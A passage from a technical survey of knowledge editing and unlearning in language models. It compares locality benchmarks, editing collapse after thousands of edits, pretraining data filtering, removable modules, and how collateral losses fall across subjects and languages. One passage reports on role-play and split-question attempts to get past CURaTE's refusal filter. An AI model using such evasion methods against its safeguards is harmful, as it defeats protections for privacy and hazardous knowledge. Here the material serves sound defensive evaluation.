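CounterFact has 21,919 false edits, and its neighbours are subjects that share the edited fact's original answer. For an edit that moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, the neighbours are other organisations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, Agricultural Bank and the broadcaster TRT Haber. The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about these neighbours for which the model still gives "Ankara" a higher probability than "Glasgow". Meng and colleagues chose these neighbours because they expected the neighbours' keys to lie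 close to the edited key, where an edit spills over most.

The ROME paper ran both tests on GPT-2 XL, one edit at a time. KE and MEND train a second network to compute the parameter changes.

| Method | zsRE, random question | CounterFact, neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.2 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 23.2 | 40.4 |
| KE | 24.9 | 30.9 |
| MEND | 24.1 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 24.2 | 75.4 |

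All four methods look harmless on zsRE, and KE even seems to help, but three of them score below 50 on CounterFact. Meng and colleagues conclude that the zsRE score is not a sensitive measure of damage, since random questions are rarely closely related to the edit.

The zsRE score measures accuracy on random questions, whereas papers often define locality as the share of answers that don't change. An unedited model would score 100 by that definition, but GPT-2 XL answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly before editing. An edit can replace one wrong answer with another without affecting the score. The score can still detect a general collapse. After ROME made 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J one after another, accuracy on the random questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9%, while MEMIT kept it at 26.6%.

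CounterFact also misses some kinds of damage. A model passes the Red Crescent prompt if it ranks Ankara above Glasgow, even if it would actually answer Istanbul or gibberish. The neighbourhood prompts don't test other facts about Gazi University, facts about organisations that really are in Glasgow, or the neighbours' other properties, and they don't test reasoning or writing. Neither dataset's score separates results by the groups of people the facts concern.

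The scale also misleads. Since each prompt compares two answers, a model whose probabilities carried no information would score about 50. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in batches of 100:

| Method | CounterFact, neighbours | zsRE, random question |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.5 | 31.9 |
| MEMIT | 51.6 | 18.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 67.9 | 32.6 |

AlphaEdit clearly beats MEMIT, but it still lost more than half of the model's margin over 50 on the neighbours, despite its proof of preservation. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the neighbours' keys can depend on directions that AlphaEdit treats as free to change.

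Gupta and colleagues found that the size of the Wikipedia sample hardly affects these scores. For GPT-J, about 32,000 tokens gave nearly the same CounterFact results as 44 million, and Llama 2 needed about 0.25% of the original number of tokens. The larger sample could have been a waste of computing time, or CounterFact could be failing to test what the extra text protects, such as knowledge that rarely comes up. Gupta and colleagues left the effects on general abilities and repeated editing to later work.

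### What later tests added

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier et al., 2023) introduced CounterFact+, which places the edit in front of each neighbourhood prompt. For an edit about Gazi University, the model would first read that the university's headquarters are in Glasgow, and then have to complete "Agricultural Bank is headquartered in". A model can pass the plain prompt and fail the longer one, much as unlearned models fail ordinary questions that follow a question about the removed subject.

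*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) questions how neighbours are chosen. It argues that an edit's side effects follow similarity inside the model, which differs from what people consider related. If so, choosing neighbours because they share an answer, as the bank and the university do, is only a guess at which facts the edit will damage.

*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu and colleagues, 2024) looked beyond neighbouring facts and tracked how GPT-2 XL and Llama models did on general tasks as the number of edits grew. It tested four editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT. Its remedy, RECT, limits how much each edit may change the weights. But when Fang and colleagues tested RECT and other earlier methods on Llama 3, scores on six language tasks were close to zero after 2,000 edits. With AlphaEdit, the model kept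 its scores up to 3,000 edits, when the test ended.

Some recent papers routinely report general ability. *SCAN* (2026), for instance, lists it alongside locality and measures it with tests such as MMLU.

### Current methods after thousands of edits

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced AlphaEdit's main editing scores and then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows CounterFact results for the same Llama 3 model.

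| Number of edits | New fact more likely than old | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | 89.5 |
| 2,000 | 99.3 | 69.0 |
| 5,000 | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| 10,000 | 69.4 | 52.9 |

By 5,000 edits, both scores were no better than a coin toss. The model's MMLU score (here an F1 score, which combines precision and recall) fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by the end, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1. The model also got worse at XSTest, which checks whether it refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe.

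Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the free directions may fill up, since the projection comes from one fixed sample while the edits accumulate. That fits the theory, but it doesn't easily explain the results for GPT-J, whose edit success fell to 48% at 5,000 edits and was back at 98% at 10,000. They can't say whether this was a real recovery or a fault in the test. They also found incoherent text after 2,000 edits even where the probability scores matched those in the original paper, though a bug in the released code may be part of the cause.

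The guarantee also depends on the model's design. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, where the neighbourhood score fell by only 4 points. Most edits failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, and Gemma 2's accuracy on the random zsRE questions fell from 12.4% to 0.5%.

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, reports a much earlier collapse. After 1,000 edits with published settings, three of five combinations of model and method scored at chance on MMLU, although edit success was still 100% and neighbourhood locality looked normal. But on Llama 3, the neighbourhood score had already dropped to chance at 5,000 edits, around the point where the MMLU decline began, so neither test can replace the other.

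Anand then tested 174 unedited facts for damage that MMLU misses. Each test gave the model a passage that agreed or disagreed with the model's answer from memory, and Anand measured how strongly the model preferred one answer to the other. To check whether stronger preferences meant fewer errors, Anand counted errors on the cases with the strongest preferences, then gradually included the rest. The third column below gives the rise in the average error rate over all these cut-offs. The last column comes from a separate test in which the model searched a collection and always received one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading document. LoRA, used here with cautious settings, trains small matrices added to the model's own.

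| Qwen2.5-7B after 1,000 edits | MMLU | Rise in average error | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.8% | 0 | 59.2% |
| Random change of matching size | 62.5% | 0.005 | not reported |
| Cautious LoRA | 62.8% | 0.107 | 47.1% |
| MEMIT | 60.5% | 0.102 | 45.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 27.5% | 0.164 | 2.9% |

With LoRA, the MMLU score did not change, but the model became much worse at choosing which document to rely on. No locality test would show this, because the model's answers when it is given no document can stay the same.

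"Didn't move" needs some care. Every MMLU score in the paper is a multiple of 1/400, so the test probably had 400 questions, roughly seven per subject, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. The LoRA model's perplexity on ordinary text also roughly tripled. Anand computed the covariance for both MEMIT and AlphaEdit from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000. The smaller retain set may have contributed to AlphaEdit's collapse, but the paper has no run with the full one.

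The choice of general test also matters here. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit and RECT lose accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The paper's own method kept stable scores on those two tests and on four others. Its perplexity on WikiText rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. Methods that compute their covariance from Wikipedia were built to protect the kind of text in WikiText, so a good score there is weak evidence that they preserve a model's ability in code or chemistry.

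### When a neighbouring fact should change

Changes outside the edit are sometimes correct, though the promises above treat them all as damage. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) gives the example of an edit that makes Claudia Sheinbaum the president of Mexico, and says that the capital of France should still be Paris afterwards. But the answer to "Where was the president of Mexico born?" should change to Sheinbaum's birthplace.

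*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests such consequences. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) lists the benchmark's six criteria, which cover both changes the edit requires and facts it should leave alone. Suppose the surgeon moves to a hospital in another city and the company edits the model to give her new employer.

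| Criterion | What it would check after the surgeon's move |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | The new hospital's staff now includes her |
| Compositionality I | The city she works in is the new hospital's city |
| Compositionality II | A question about "the inventor's employer", for the operation she helped develop, gets the new answer |
| Subject aliasing | Her maiden name leads to the new hospital too |
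| Preservation | If she also teaches at a university, that job is still there |
| Relation specificity | Her birth date is the same |

Cohen and colleagues found that the editing methods of the time often failed to make the required changes. *RIPPLECOT* reports the worst results on the two compositional criteria, which need two steps of reasoning. Cohen and colleagues' benchmark covers only single edits and consequences at most two steps away, so it doesn't test how thousands of edits interact.

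CounterFact can penalise a model for correctly inferring a consequence of an edit. One of its edits moves Lower Assam, a region of India, to Romania. The edit's neighbours are other places in India, and the rule for choosing them doesn't exclude towns inside Lower Assam. If Barpeta, one of those towns, were chosen, the model would lose a point for placing it in Romania, although the edit implies that it is there.

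The formulas have the same problem. ROME and MEMIT penalise every change at an existing key, whether the change introduces an error or follows correctly from the edit. AlphaEdit goes further and tries to prevent such changes. If the Wikipedia sample includes an article on Barpeta, the retain set contains text that the edit has made false, and the method still protects it.

Reducing spillover from an edit may also reduce its correct consequences. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes earlier research that linked harmful side effects to similar embeddings and useful ones to similar gradients. If both kinds spread through the same overlaps, a method that only limits overlap will suppress both. *ChainEdit* instead uses logical rules to work out which other facts should change. This makes the boundary of the edit explicit, but someone has to supply or check the rules.

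In Cohen and colleagues' tests, the best results came from a method that put the new fact in the prompt and left the parameters unchanged. The model could then infer some of the consequences. But no method can infer facts that the edit doesn't determine. The surgeon's new job determines which city she works in but not whether her husband moved too, so a locality test that requires his old address to stay the same rests on the assumption that he stayed.

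## Whether methods without retain data avoid the choice

Even when a method uses no retain data, someone still decides what to preserve, though usually at a less visible point. Some of these methods train on the forget set alone. Others leave the model unchanged and block certain questions, and others keep the unwanted material out of training or confine it to parts of the model that can be switched off.

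### Training on the forget set alone

Gradient ascent without a retain term needs only the trained model and the forget set. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) proved in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that a method with only these two inputs can't always match retraining.

Their simplest example is a learner that stores only the smallest number labelled positive. It stores 3 whether the positive numbers are 3, 4 and 9 or 3, 8 and 9. Retraining without the 3 would give 4 in the first case and 8 in the second. A forget-only method receives the same model and the same request to forget 3 in both cases, so it can't get both right.

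The theorem requires the method to come within a distance ε of the retrained model for every dataset and every request up to a given size. When asked to forget nothing, the method must also leave the model roughly where it was, since otherwise a method that always returned the same useless model would pass. Suppose N datasets produce the same model, but deleting the same examples from each leads to N retrained models that lie far apart. For learners without randomness, one form of the bound is then

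$$\varepsilon \ \ge\ \log N + \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,\log(1-u)$$

Here α > 1 sets which Rényi divergence measures distance, and u is the chance that an empty request moves the model too far. The method produces the same distribution of outputs in all N cases, so it must place some probability near each of the N retrained models. Those probabilities can't add up to more than one, and the guarantee gets weaker as N grows. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, no finite ε works for all datasets, even when the request covers a single example.

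A model can avoid the need for retain data by storing more about its training data. In one construction with 1,024 possible positions per example, the smallest-number learner's output carries 10 bits of information about its data, but unlearning up to 20 examples exactly would require at least 200 bits.

These are worst-case results for simple learners, and they don't show that forget-only unlearning must fail in language models. Language models memorise a lot of their training text, and Radić and colleagues leave open whether a method could use that. Methods such as gradient ascent and NPO are also designed for a weaker goal than matching a retrained model.

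The theorem does matter for knowledge that the forget and retained data share. A model retrained without the article about the surgeon's lawsuit would lose the hospital anaesthetist's name if that article was the only source for it, but not if a staff page in the retained data also gave it. The forget set is the same in both cases, and the original model might answer equally well in both. Unless the original model retains some trace of its sources, a forget-only method can't determine whether the name should be kept.

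In practice, when a method uses no retain data, the wording of the forget set determines much of what the model loses. Jin and colleagues used no retain data in their main RWKU experiment, and the damage to neighbouring knowledge still depended heavily on the text used for gradient ascent. Choosing the forget text and when to stop training also means choosing what the model keeps.

### Filters in front of the model

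CURaTE, the method Bae and colleagues propose, never changes the language model. It works in five steps, the first two before release:

1. A language model takes 6,000 ordinary questions and writes rewordings with the same answer, as well as similar-looking questions with different answers.
2. A small embedding model trains on these pairs until rewordings lie close together and look-alikes lie apart.
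3. When a forget request arrives, the system stores its embedding.
4. When a user asks something, the system compares the question's embedding with every stored request and takes the highest similarity.
5. If that similarity reaches a threshold, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

With U for the embedding model, p for the user's question and $f_i$ for the stored requests, the system refuses when

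$$\max_i\ \cos\left(U(p),\,U(f_i)\right) \ \ge\ \delta$$

Processing a batch of requests took 0.04 seconds, compared with three to five and a half minutes for the methods that retrain the model or an added component.

The threshold δ determines which harmless questions the system blocks. Suppose the surgeon's birth date is a stored request, and a question about her husband's birth date has a similarity of 0.75 to it. The system answers the question if δ is 0.8 but refuses if δ is 0.7. Bae and colleagues used 0.9 on two benchmarks and 0.8 on the other two. When they tested attempts to get around the filter, lowering δ from 0.8 to 0.7 raised the share of role-play attempts it caught from 78% to 96%, and the share of questions split into pieces from 41% to over 65%. That test doesn't measure how many more harmless questions a lower threshold would block, so a company worried about attackers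 could lower δ without noticing that loss.

These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model after the last batch of requests, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Test | Original model | With CURaTE |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, forgotten authors | 0.509 | 0.043 |
| TOFU, other authors | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| TOFU, harmless look-alike questions | 0.599 | 0.597 |
| TruthfulQA, harmless look-alike questions | 0.701 | 0.593 |
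| CommonsenseQA, general questions | 0.826 | 0.815 |

The TruthfulQA row shows a loss of about 15% of the original score. One of the TruthfulQA questions to forget asks which EU countries have big oil reserves, and its harmless look-alike asks which are known for producing wine. The score on the general test fell by only one point.

TOFU's look-alike score is less reassuring than it seems. For benchmarks about people, the instructions for writing look-alike questions ruled out all names and asked for answers that a small model would know, so these questions cannot test whether the filter blocks questions about someone with the same surname. Another benchmark, RETURN, comes closer to such a test because it has ten facts to forget and ten to keep about each target person. Bae and colleagues report a negligible loss on RETURN.

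On average across four benchmarks, 90% of the questions the filter blocked were forbidden. When the embedding model was trained on random questions instead of the look-alikes, that figure fell to 58%, although the filter blocked almost every forbidden question. So the look-alike pairs largely serve as a retain set by training the filter to distinguish forbidden questions from permitted ones.

The filter also covers individual questions rather than a whole subject. To "forget" biology, the system stored 1,192 biology questions and was tested on rewordings of them.

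### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep unwanted material out of the training data, which leaves nothing to remove later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for the biology that WMDP tests, training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

Their first filter is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. A language model extracted them from papers in WMDP's biology forget set, and further checks removed terms that were too general. A term could stay on the list even if only 40% of its occurrences were in the forget papers, so some listed terms may be more common in ordinary biology. A published sample includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly". The filter flags any document that contains at least two listed terms.

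Their second filter is a classifier that checks flagged documents and can keep them in the training data. Its own training examples of documents to keep came partly from the WMDP biology retain set that Li and colleagues had left unused. A model trained on the filtered data has no retain loss, but a retain set still helped determine what that data included.

The "strong" filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents (about 35 million) in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The "weak" filter used the classifier in the final stage only, where it removed 4.96%. The classifier rejected a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. A cut-off of 0.5 removed 2.02% of the documents in the final stage.

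| Test (accuracy in per cent) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, without easily guessed questions | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, answer options not shown together | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |

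O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering did not harm unrelated abilities, and the table mostly supports this conclusion. But the seven-point rise on LAMBADA probably has little to do with removing virology. This suggests that scores can vary by several points between training runs for other reasons, so a small loss could go unnoticed.

They also divided MMLU into 53 subjects far from the target and two biology subjects that they wanted to keep. They left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with WMDP, so they have no retention test for virology, the subject that RMU damaged most.

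The filters removed a lot of harmless text. In a labelled test set that included web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. Even the weak filter removed a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, and an article on a cancelled basketball tournament. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the losses may affect the model in ways that standard benchmarks don't measure. They write that they "do not confront this challenge here" about deciding where acceptable knowledge ends, and they use WMDP as the target.

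### Later work on filtering

Filtering smaller pieces of text can reduce how much harmless text is lost. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to keep the neighbouring subject of biology. Their classifier marks individual tokens, so a paragraph on cell biology can survive in an article that also discusses treatment. For the same loss of medical knowledge, this preserved biology better than removing whole documents. The developer still has to set the classifier's threshold, and Rathi and Radford tested thresholds that removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens.

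Rathi and Radford report no noticeable loss on MMLU's biology subjects, other sciences or the humanities. But they count virology, anatomy and medical genetics as medicine, so they aimed for lower scores in those subjects. Li and colleagues treated a drop on MMLU's 166 virology questions as collateral damage, and O'Brien and colleagues left the same questions out.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also targets medical knowledge, and adds gradient ascent to training on filtered text. With a 1-billion-parameter model, restoring the knowledge then took more than twenty times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi use held-out text and downstream tasks to check what survives, and find that stronger suppression comes with worse performance on the retained text.

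Developers tend to describe their filters briefly. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that no company that mentioned filtering for harmful content gave precise details of what or how much it had removed. The filtering section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists duplicates, sexual content and some categories of personal data, including data "undesirable on integrity grounds". It doesn't describe how the filter detects them or give the share of text removed.

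Filtering also seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). However, a broad domain has more harmless knowledge in and around it.

### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Another approach lets the model learn the subject, but only in parameters that the developer can later switch off. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved part. The model trained on a tenth of the other articles with that part switched off, and on the rest normally. After training, setting the reserved parameters to zero removed most of the model's knowledge of biology.

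They checked three neighbouring subjects: medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without the articles on biology or any of the three neighbours. Removing only the biology articles made the model worse at predicting text on the neighbouring subjects, even though every article on those subjects was still in the training data. Some of a model's ability to predict text on medicine evidently comes from articles labelled as biology.

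On neighbouring topics, the model with removable parameters scored between the two filtered models, and it did worse on biology than either. It also learned general knowledge about 6% more slowly. The evidence covers only how well small models predict text, not whether they can answer questions. The boundary between biology and neighbouring topics came from Wikipedia's automatic topic labels, with one topic per article, so an article on a disease counted as either biology or medicine.

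*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), a project of AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The rest of the training data, called "core" data, was educational web pages, general scientific papers and other code. One setting, 50% for these four subjects, controls how often text from a module's subject may also change the model's core. A higher value lets the core learn more of what the subject shares with everything else, but leaves more of the subject in the model after its module is removed.

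In tests with up to 5 billion parameters, their method closely matched separate models trained on filtered data. The three main scores cover the core data as a whole, the modules left on and the modules switched off. General biology is only one part of the core score, so the average could hide a loss there, just as the MMLU average hides a loss in virology.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) takes an existing model made of many "experts", only some of which process each token, and moves hazardous knowledge into the experts chosen for removal. Hazardous text changes only those experts. General text trains the original experts, and the hazardous knowledge they already hold fades because that text does not reinforce it. Harmless knowledge missing from the general text would presumably not be reinforced either, so the general text acts as a retain set.

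Marking hazardous material instead of removing it still requires someone to decide what is hazardous. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that hazardous and harmless knowledge share too much vocabulary for keywords to separate them. Its method puts a special marker before hazardous sentences during further training and teaches the model to refuse questions about them. The model's refusals were more precise when it retained more of the hazardous domain, but they depend on which sentences were marked.

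### Where each approach sets the boundary

| Approach | What sets the boundary | Can anyone inspect it? | Can it change after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on forget data alone | The forget text and the stopping point | The text can be published, but the effects have to be tested for | Only with more training |
| Filter in front of the model | Stored requests, the embedding model's training pairs and the threshold | The operator can see which request blocked a question | Yes, at once |
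| Filtered training data | The blocklist, the classifier's examples and its cut-off | Yes, if the developer publishes them | Only with more training, though the model can use documents in the prompt |
| Removable parameters | Labels on the training text and how much the core may learn from it | Yes, if the developer publishes them | Modules can go on or off, but moving a topic between them takes more training |

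Publishing the boundary can conflict with its purpose. A list of stored privacy requests would reveal what people wanted forgotten, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered dataset as a precaution.

Easier correction also comes with weaker protection. If CURaTE wrongly refuses questions about the surgeon's husband, the company can fix the error the same day, but anyone who has the model's weights can run it without the filter. Filtering the training data gives much stronger protection. The models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. If such a model knew too little virology, a doctor could paste in a paper and ask about it, but putting the knowledge back into the model could take a great deal of training.

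## Which users bear the losses

Wherever a developer draws the boundary between what a model should forget and what it should retain, only a minority of users ask questions close to it. A model that loses its knowledge of virology becomes much less useful to a virology student, but a tax adviser won't notice the change. The usual tests record subjects and languages but not who is asking, so part of what follows is inference.

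| Group | What researchers have measured | What has to be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| People who work near a removed subject | Exam scores in that subject, before and after | How much worse the answers to their own questions get |
| Speakers of other languages | Recall of invented or recent facts in up to ten languages | What removing hazardous knowledge costs them |
| Demographic groups | Errors about people in each group | Whether members of the group also get worse answers as users |

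### People who work near a removed subject

If $q_k$ is the share of a user's questions that concern subject k, the expected loss for that user is

$$\sum_k q_k\,\left(a_k^{\text{before}} - a_k^{\text{after}}\right)$$

where $a_k$ is the model's accuracy on subject k. This is the same sum as in a utility score, but with the user's own weights.

Take a student who asks 60% virology questions and 40% college biology questions, and suppose they are as hard as the ones in MMLU. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy by 26.5 points in virology and 4.9 in college biology, so the student loses

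$$0.6 \times 26.5 + 0.4 \times 4.9 \approx 18 \text{ points}$$

while the MMLU average falls by one. Before unlearning, the model would have answered 58.7% of this student's questions correctly, almost the same as its MMLU average of 58.1%. Afterwards it would answer 40.8%, against an average of 57.1%. Every tenth of the questions that moves from college biology to virology adds about two more points to the loss.

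The next table repeats the calculation for the other two models that Li and colleagues tested, and adds a network defender whose questions are 60% computer security and 40% college computer science. Losses are in points.

| Model | MMLU average | Virology student | Network defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 1.0 | 17.9 | 12.4 |
| Yi-34B | 2.0 | 22.9 | 25.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.1 | 9.9 | 12.0 |

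The subject scores are measured, but the students and defenders and their mixes of questions are invented. No published study of unlearning or editing seems to use records of what people ask. A company with chat logs could sort the questions by subject and language and calculate these losses for its own users. Logs from before the change would be better, because people who get bad answers may stop asking.

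The evidence is thinner for clinicians. Zhu and colleagues found that scores in college medicine fell by 13.5 points after RMU, but the result comes from one model and from exam questions. RMU models do worse on harmless questions when hazardous material comes first in the prompt, and a doctor's question is likely to name a virus or describe an outbreak. Exam questions asked one at a time may therefore understate what a doctor loses.

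Li and colleagues suggest giving approved users access to the full model. This would help a hospital or a security firm, but it would probably do less for a student or for a volunteer who looks after a charity's computers, since neither has an institution to vouch for them.

### Forgetting across languages

Work on languages began with the opposite concern, that unlearning in English would leave the unwanted material available in other languages. Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on real news in English mixed with false stories in one of nine languages. They then applied gradient ascent to new versions of the false stories and ordinary training to real news. When the false stories were in a language other than English, unlearning in English removed 90% of the false answers to English questions, but only 55%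 of those to questions in the language of the false stories. In some languages with little training text, notably Armenian, false answers became more common.

Lu and Koehn stopped training if the quality of answers about real news fell by more than 20%. That rule guards against a collapse, but it allows smaller losses in what the model was supposed to keep.

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into four more languages and found that forgetting transfers best between languages that share a script and a family. After they taught a Qwen model the facts in German, unlearning in English lowered its score on German questions by 41 points, but unlearning in Chinese lowered it by only 3. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds that forgetting can transfer more easily from one language to another than in the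 reverse direction.

These results concern knowledge that should go. They don't tell a Hindi speaker how much the model still knows about everything else.

### Retained knowledge across languages

Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested that most directly in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They paired facts about similar recent events, such as the hurricanes Helene and Milton, so that each fact to forget had a close match to keep. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model these facts in ten languages, including English, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali. Then they ran unlearning in one language at a time, with both the forget and retain questions in that language, and tested the model in all ten.

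The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the right one, averaged over the ten choices of language for unlearning.

| Model | Facts to keep, same language | Facts to keep, other nine | Facts to forget, same language | Facts to forget, other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 70% | 70% | 7% | 7% |
| NPO | 68% | 28% | 1% | 3% |
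| SimNPO | 73% | 32% | 3% | 7% |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

With NPO and SimNPO, forgetting spread almost completely to the other nine languages, but the protection from the retain questions did not spread. The retrained model kept the retained facts in every language, so the losses in the third column are collateral damage by the strictest definition. In a related experiment where the unlearning was done in Arabic, the overlap between NPO's answers about retained facts and the correct answers was 0.60 in Arabic and averaged 0.03 in the other languages.

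Suppose the surgeon's former hospital serves many Bengali speakers, and the company writes all its retain questions about her colleagues in English. The model may well name the head of the cardiology ward correctly when a patient asks in English but may not when a patient asks in Bengali, and a test in English would not reveal the difference.

A general multilingual test may not reveal this damage either. Shao and colleagues also ran Belebele, a reading test, in all ten languages. In a variant where the model should forget each fact in only one language, gradient ascent lowered Belebele accuracy only from 81% to 79%, but the share of exact answers about facts the model should keep fell from at least 75% to 5% or less. Belebele supplies the passage with each question, so a model can do well without remembering any of these facts. The test did detect some damage in the main experiment, where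 NPO lowered Belebele accuracy to 57%.

*Multilingual Amnesia* (Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the reverse. The researchers made Aya-Expanse, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, unlearn two of TOFU's fictitious authors. Knowledge the model was meant to keep fell most in the language used for unlearning and less in the other nine.

The two results probably differ because the removals differed. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues removed 1% of the data, and the forgetting mostly stayed within one language. Shao and colleagues removed as many facts as they kept, and the forgetting spread to every language. In both cases, retained knowledge was damaged in roughly the same languages where the forgetting occurred, except where retain data limited the damage. The models and measures also differ, and neither paper varies the size of the forget set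 to test this explanation.

Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues also measured perplexity on ordinary web text in each language. A few of their ten cases show how unevenly the cost can fall:

| Language of unlearning | Average rise in perplexity | Language with the largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.55 | Indonesian (0.71) |
| French | 1.02 | Indonesian (1.33) |
| Hindi | 1.25 | Farsi (1.56) |
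| Farsi | 1.44 | Farsi (2.57) |

Unlearning in English did the least damage on average, and it damaged Indonesian text the most. In four of the ten cases, the largest rise was in a language other than the one used for unlearning. The rises are small, though, and how much a given rise matters can depend on the language's starting value.

Speakers of some languages also start with a less useful model. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Llama 3's utility score before any unlearning was 0.62 in English and 0.41 in Hindi. A loss of 0.1 would be about a sixth of the English score and a quarter of the Hindi score.

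Most of this evidence comes from invented or recent facts that researchers had newly taught the model in clean translations. Nobody seems to have tested whether removing hazardous biology with RMU, using English Wikipedia as retain data, harms answers about viruses more for a nurse who asks in Hindi than for one who asks in English. The results from Shao and colleagues make this a reasonable worry, though they did not test RMU.

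### Requests that come mostly from one group

People from different groups may ask for deletion at different rates, which changes what the remaining data teaches a model about each group. Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, studied this with logistic regression, long before anyone tried it on models that handle images and text. Their models predicted reoffending, income and school year from three well-known datasets. They deleted records at random, only from the racial minority, or only from the majority, and measured the gap in error rates between the two groups, a and b:

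$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}} \bigl|\,P(\hat{y}=1 \mid a, y) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid b, y)\,\bigr|$$

Here y is the true outcome and ŷ is the prediction. If a model wrongly predicts reoffending for 30% of one group and 20% of the other, and correctly predicts it for 60% and 70% respectively, the gap is 10 points.

Some unlearning methods left a wider fairness gap than retraining did. But on the income data, ordinary methods became fairer when Oesterling and colleagues deleted minority records, perhaps because those records were outliers. Deletions concentrated in one group can therefore make a model more or less fair. Oesterling and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, in which deletions make a model worse for a group and so give more of its members a reason to leave, but they did not test whether this happens.

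*Unlearning Under Imbalance* (Orsingher, De Min and colleagues, July 2026) studied the question in large models with a benchmark called FAIRGET. It has 4,000 invented people, 40,000 generated photographs of them and about 225,000 questions. The people are balanced by age, sex and ethnicity, which only the photographs show. The text gives details such as income and politics, assigned by rules that keep them nearly independent of appearance.

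The experiment runs in three steps:

1. Train a model on half of the people, so that it starts out roughly fair.
2. Unlearn a group that shares a visible trait and a detail from the text, for example half of the men with right-wing politics.
3. Show the model photographs of the other half, whom it has never seen, and check whether its guesses about their politics depend on whether they are men or women.

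The parity gap is the difference between those guesses, and zero is ideal. These results are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after unlearning half of the right-wing men. The middle columns give the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model | People to forget | People to keep | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9 | 67.2 | 4.3 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 17.2 | 67.6 | 30.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 63.1 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
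| SimNPO | 42.8 | 61.8 | 6.6 |
| FAUN | 34.8 | 57.6 | 0.2 |

The retrained model has by far the largest gap. Removing half of the right-wing men leaves data that associate being a man with not being right-wing, and the model learns that association. The gap also widened after retraining in the other three cases that Orsingher and colleagues report in detail. Those cases cover a second model and a second group, adults with low net worth. If the retrained model is the reference, this loss of fairness doesn't count as collateral damage.

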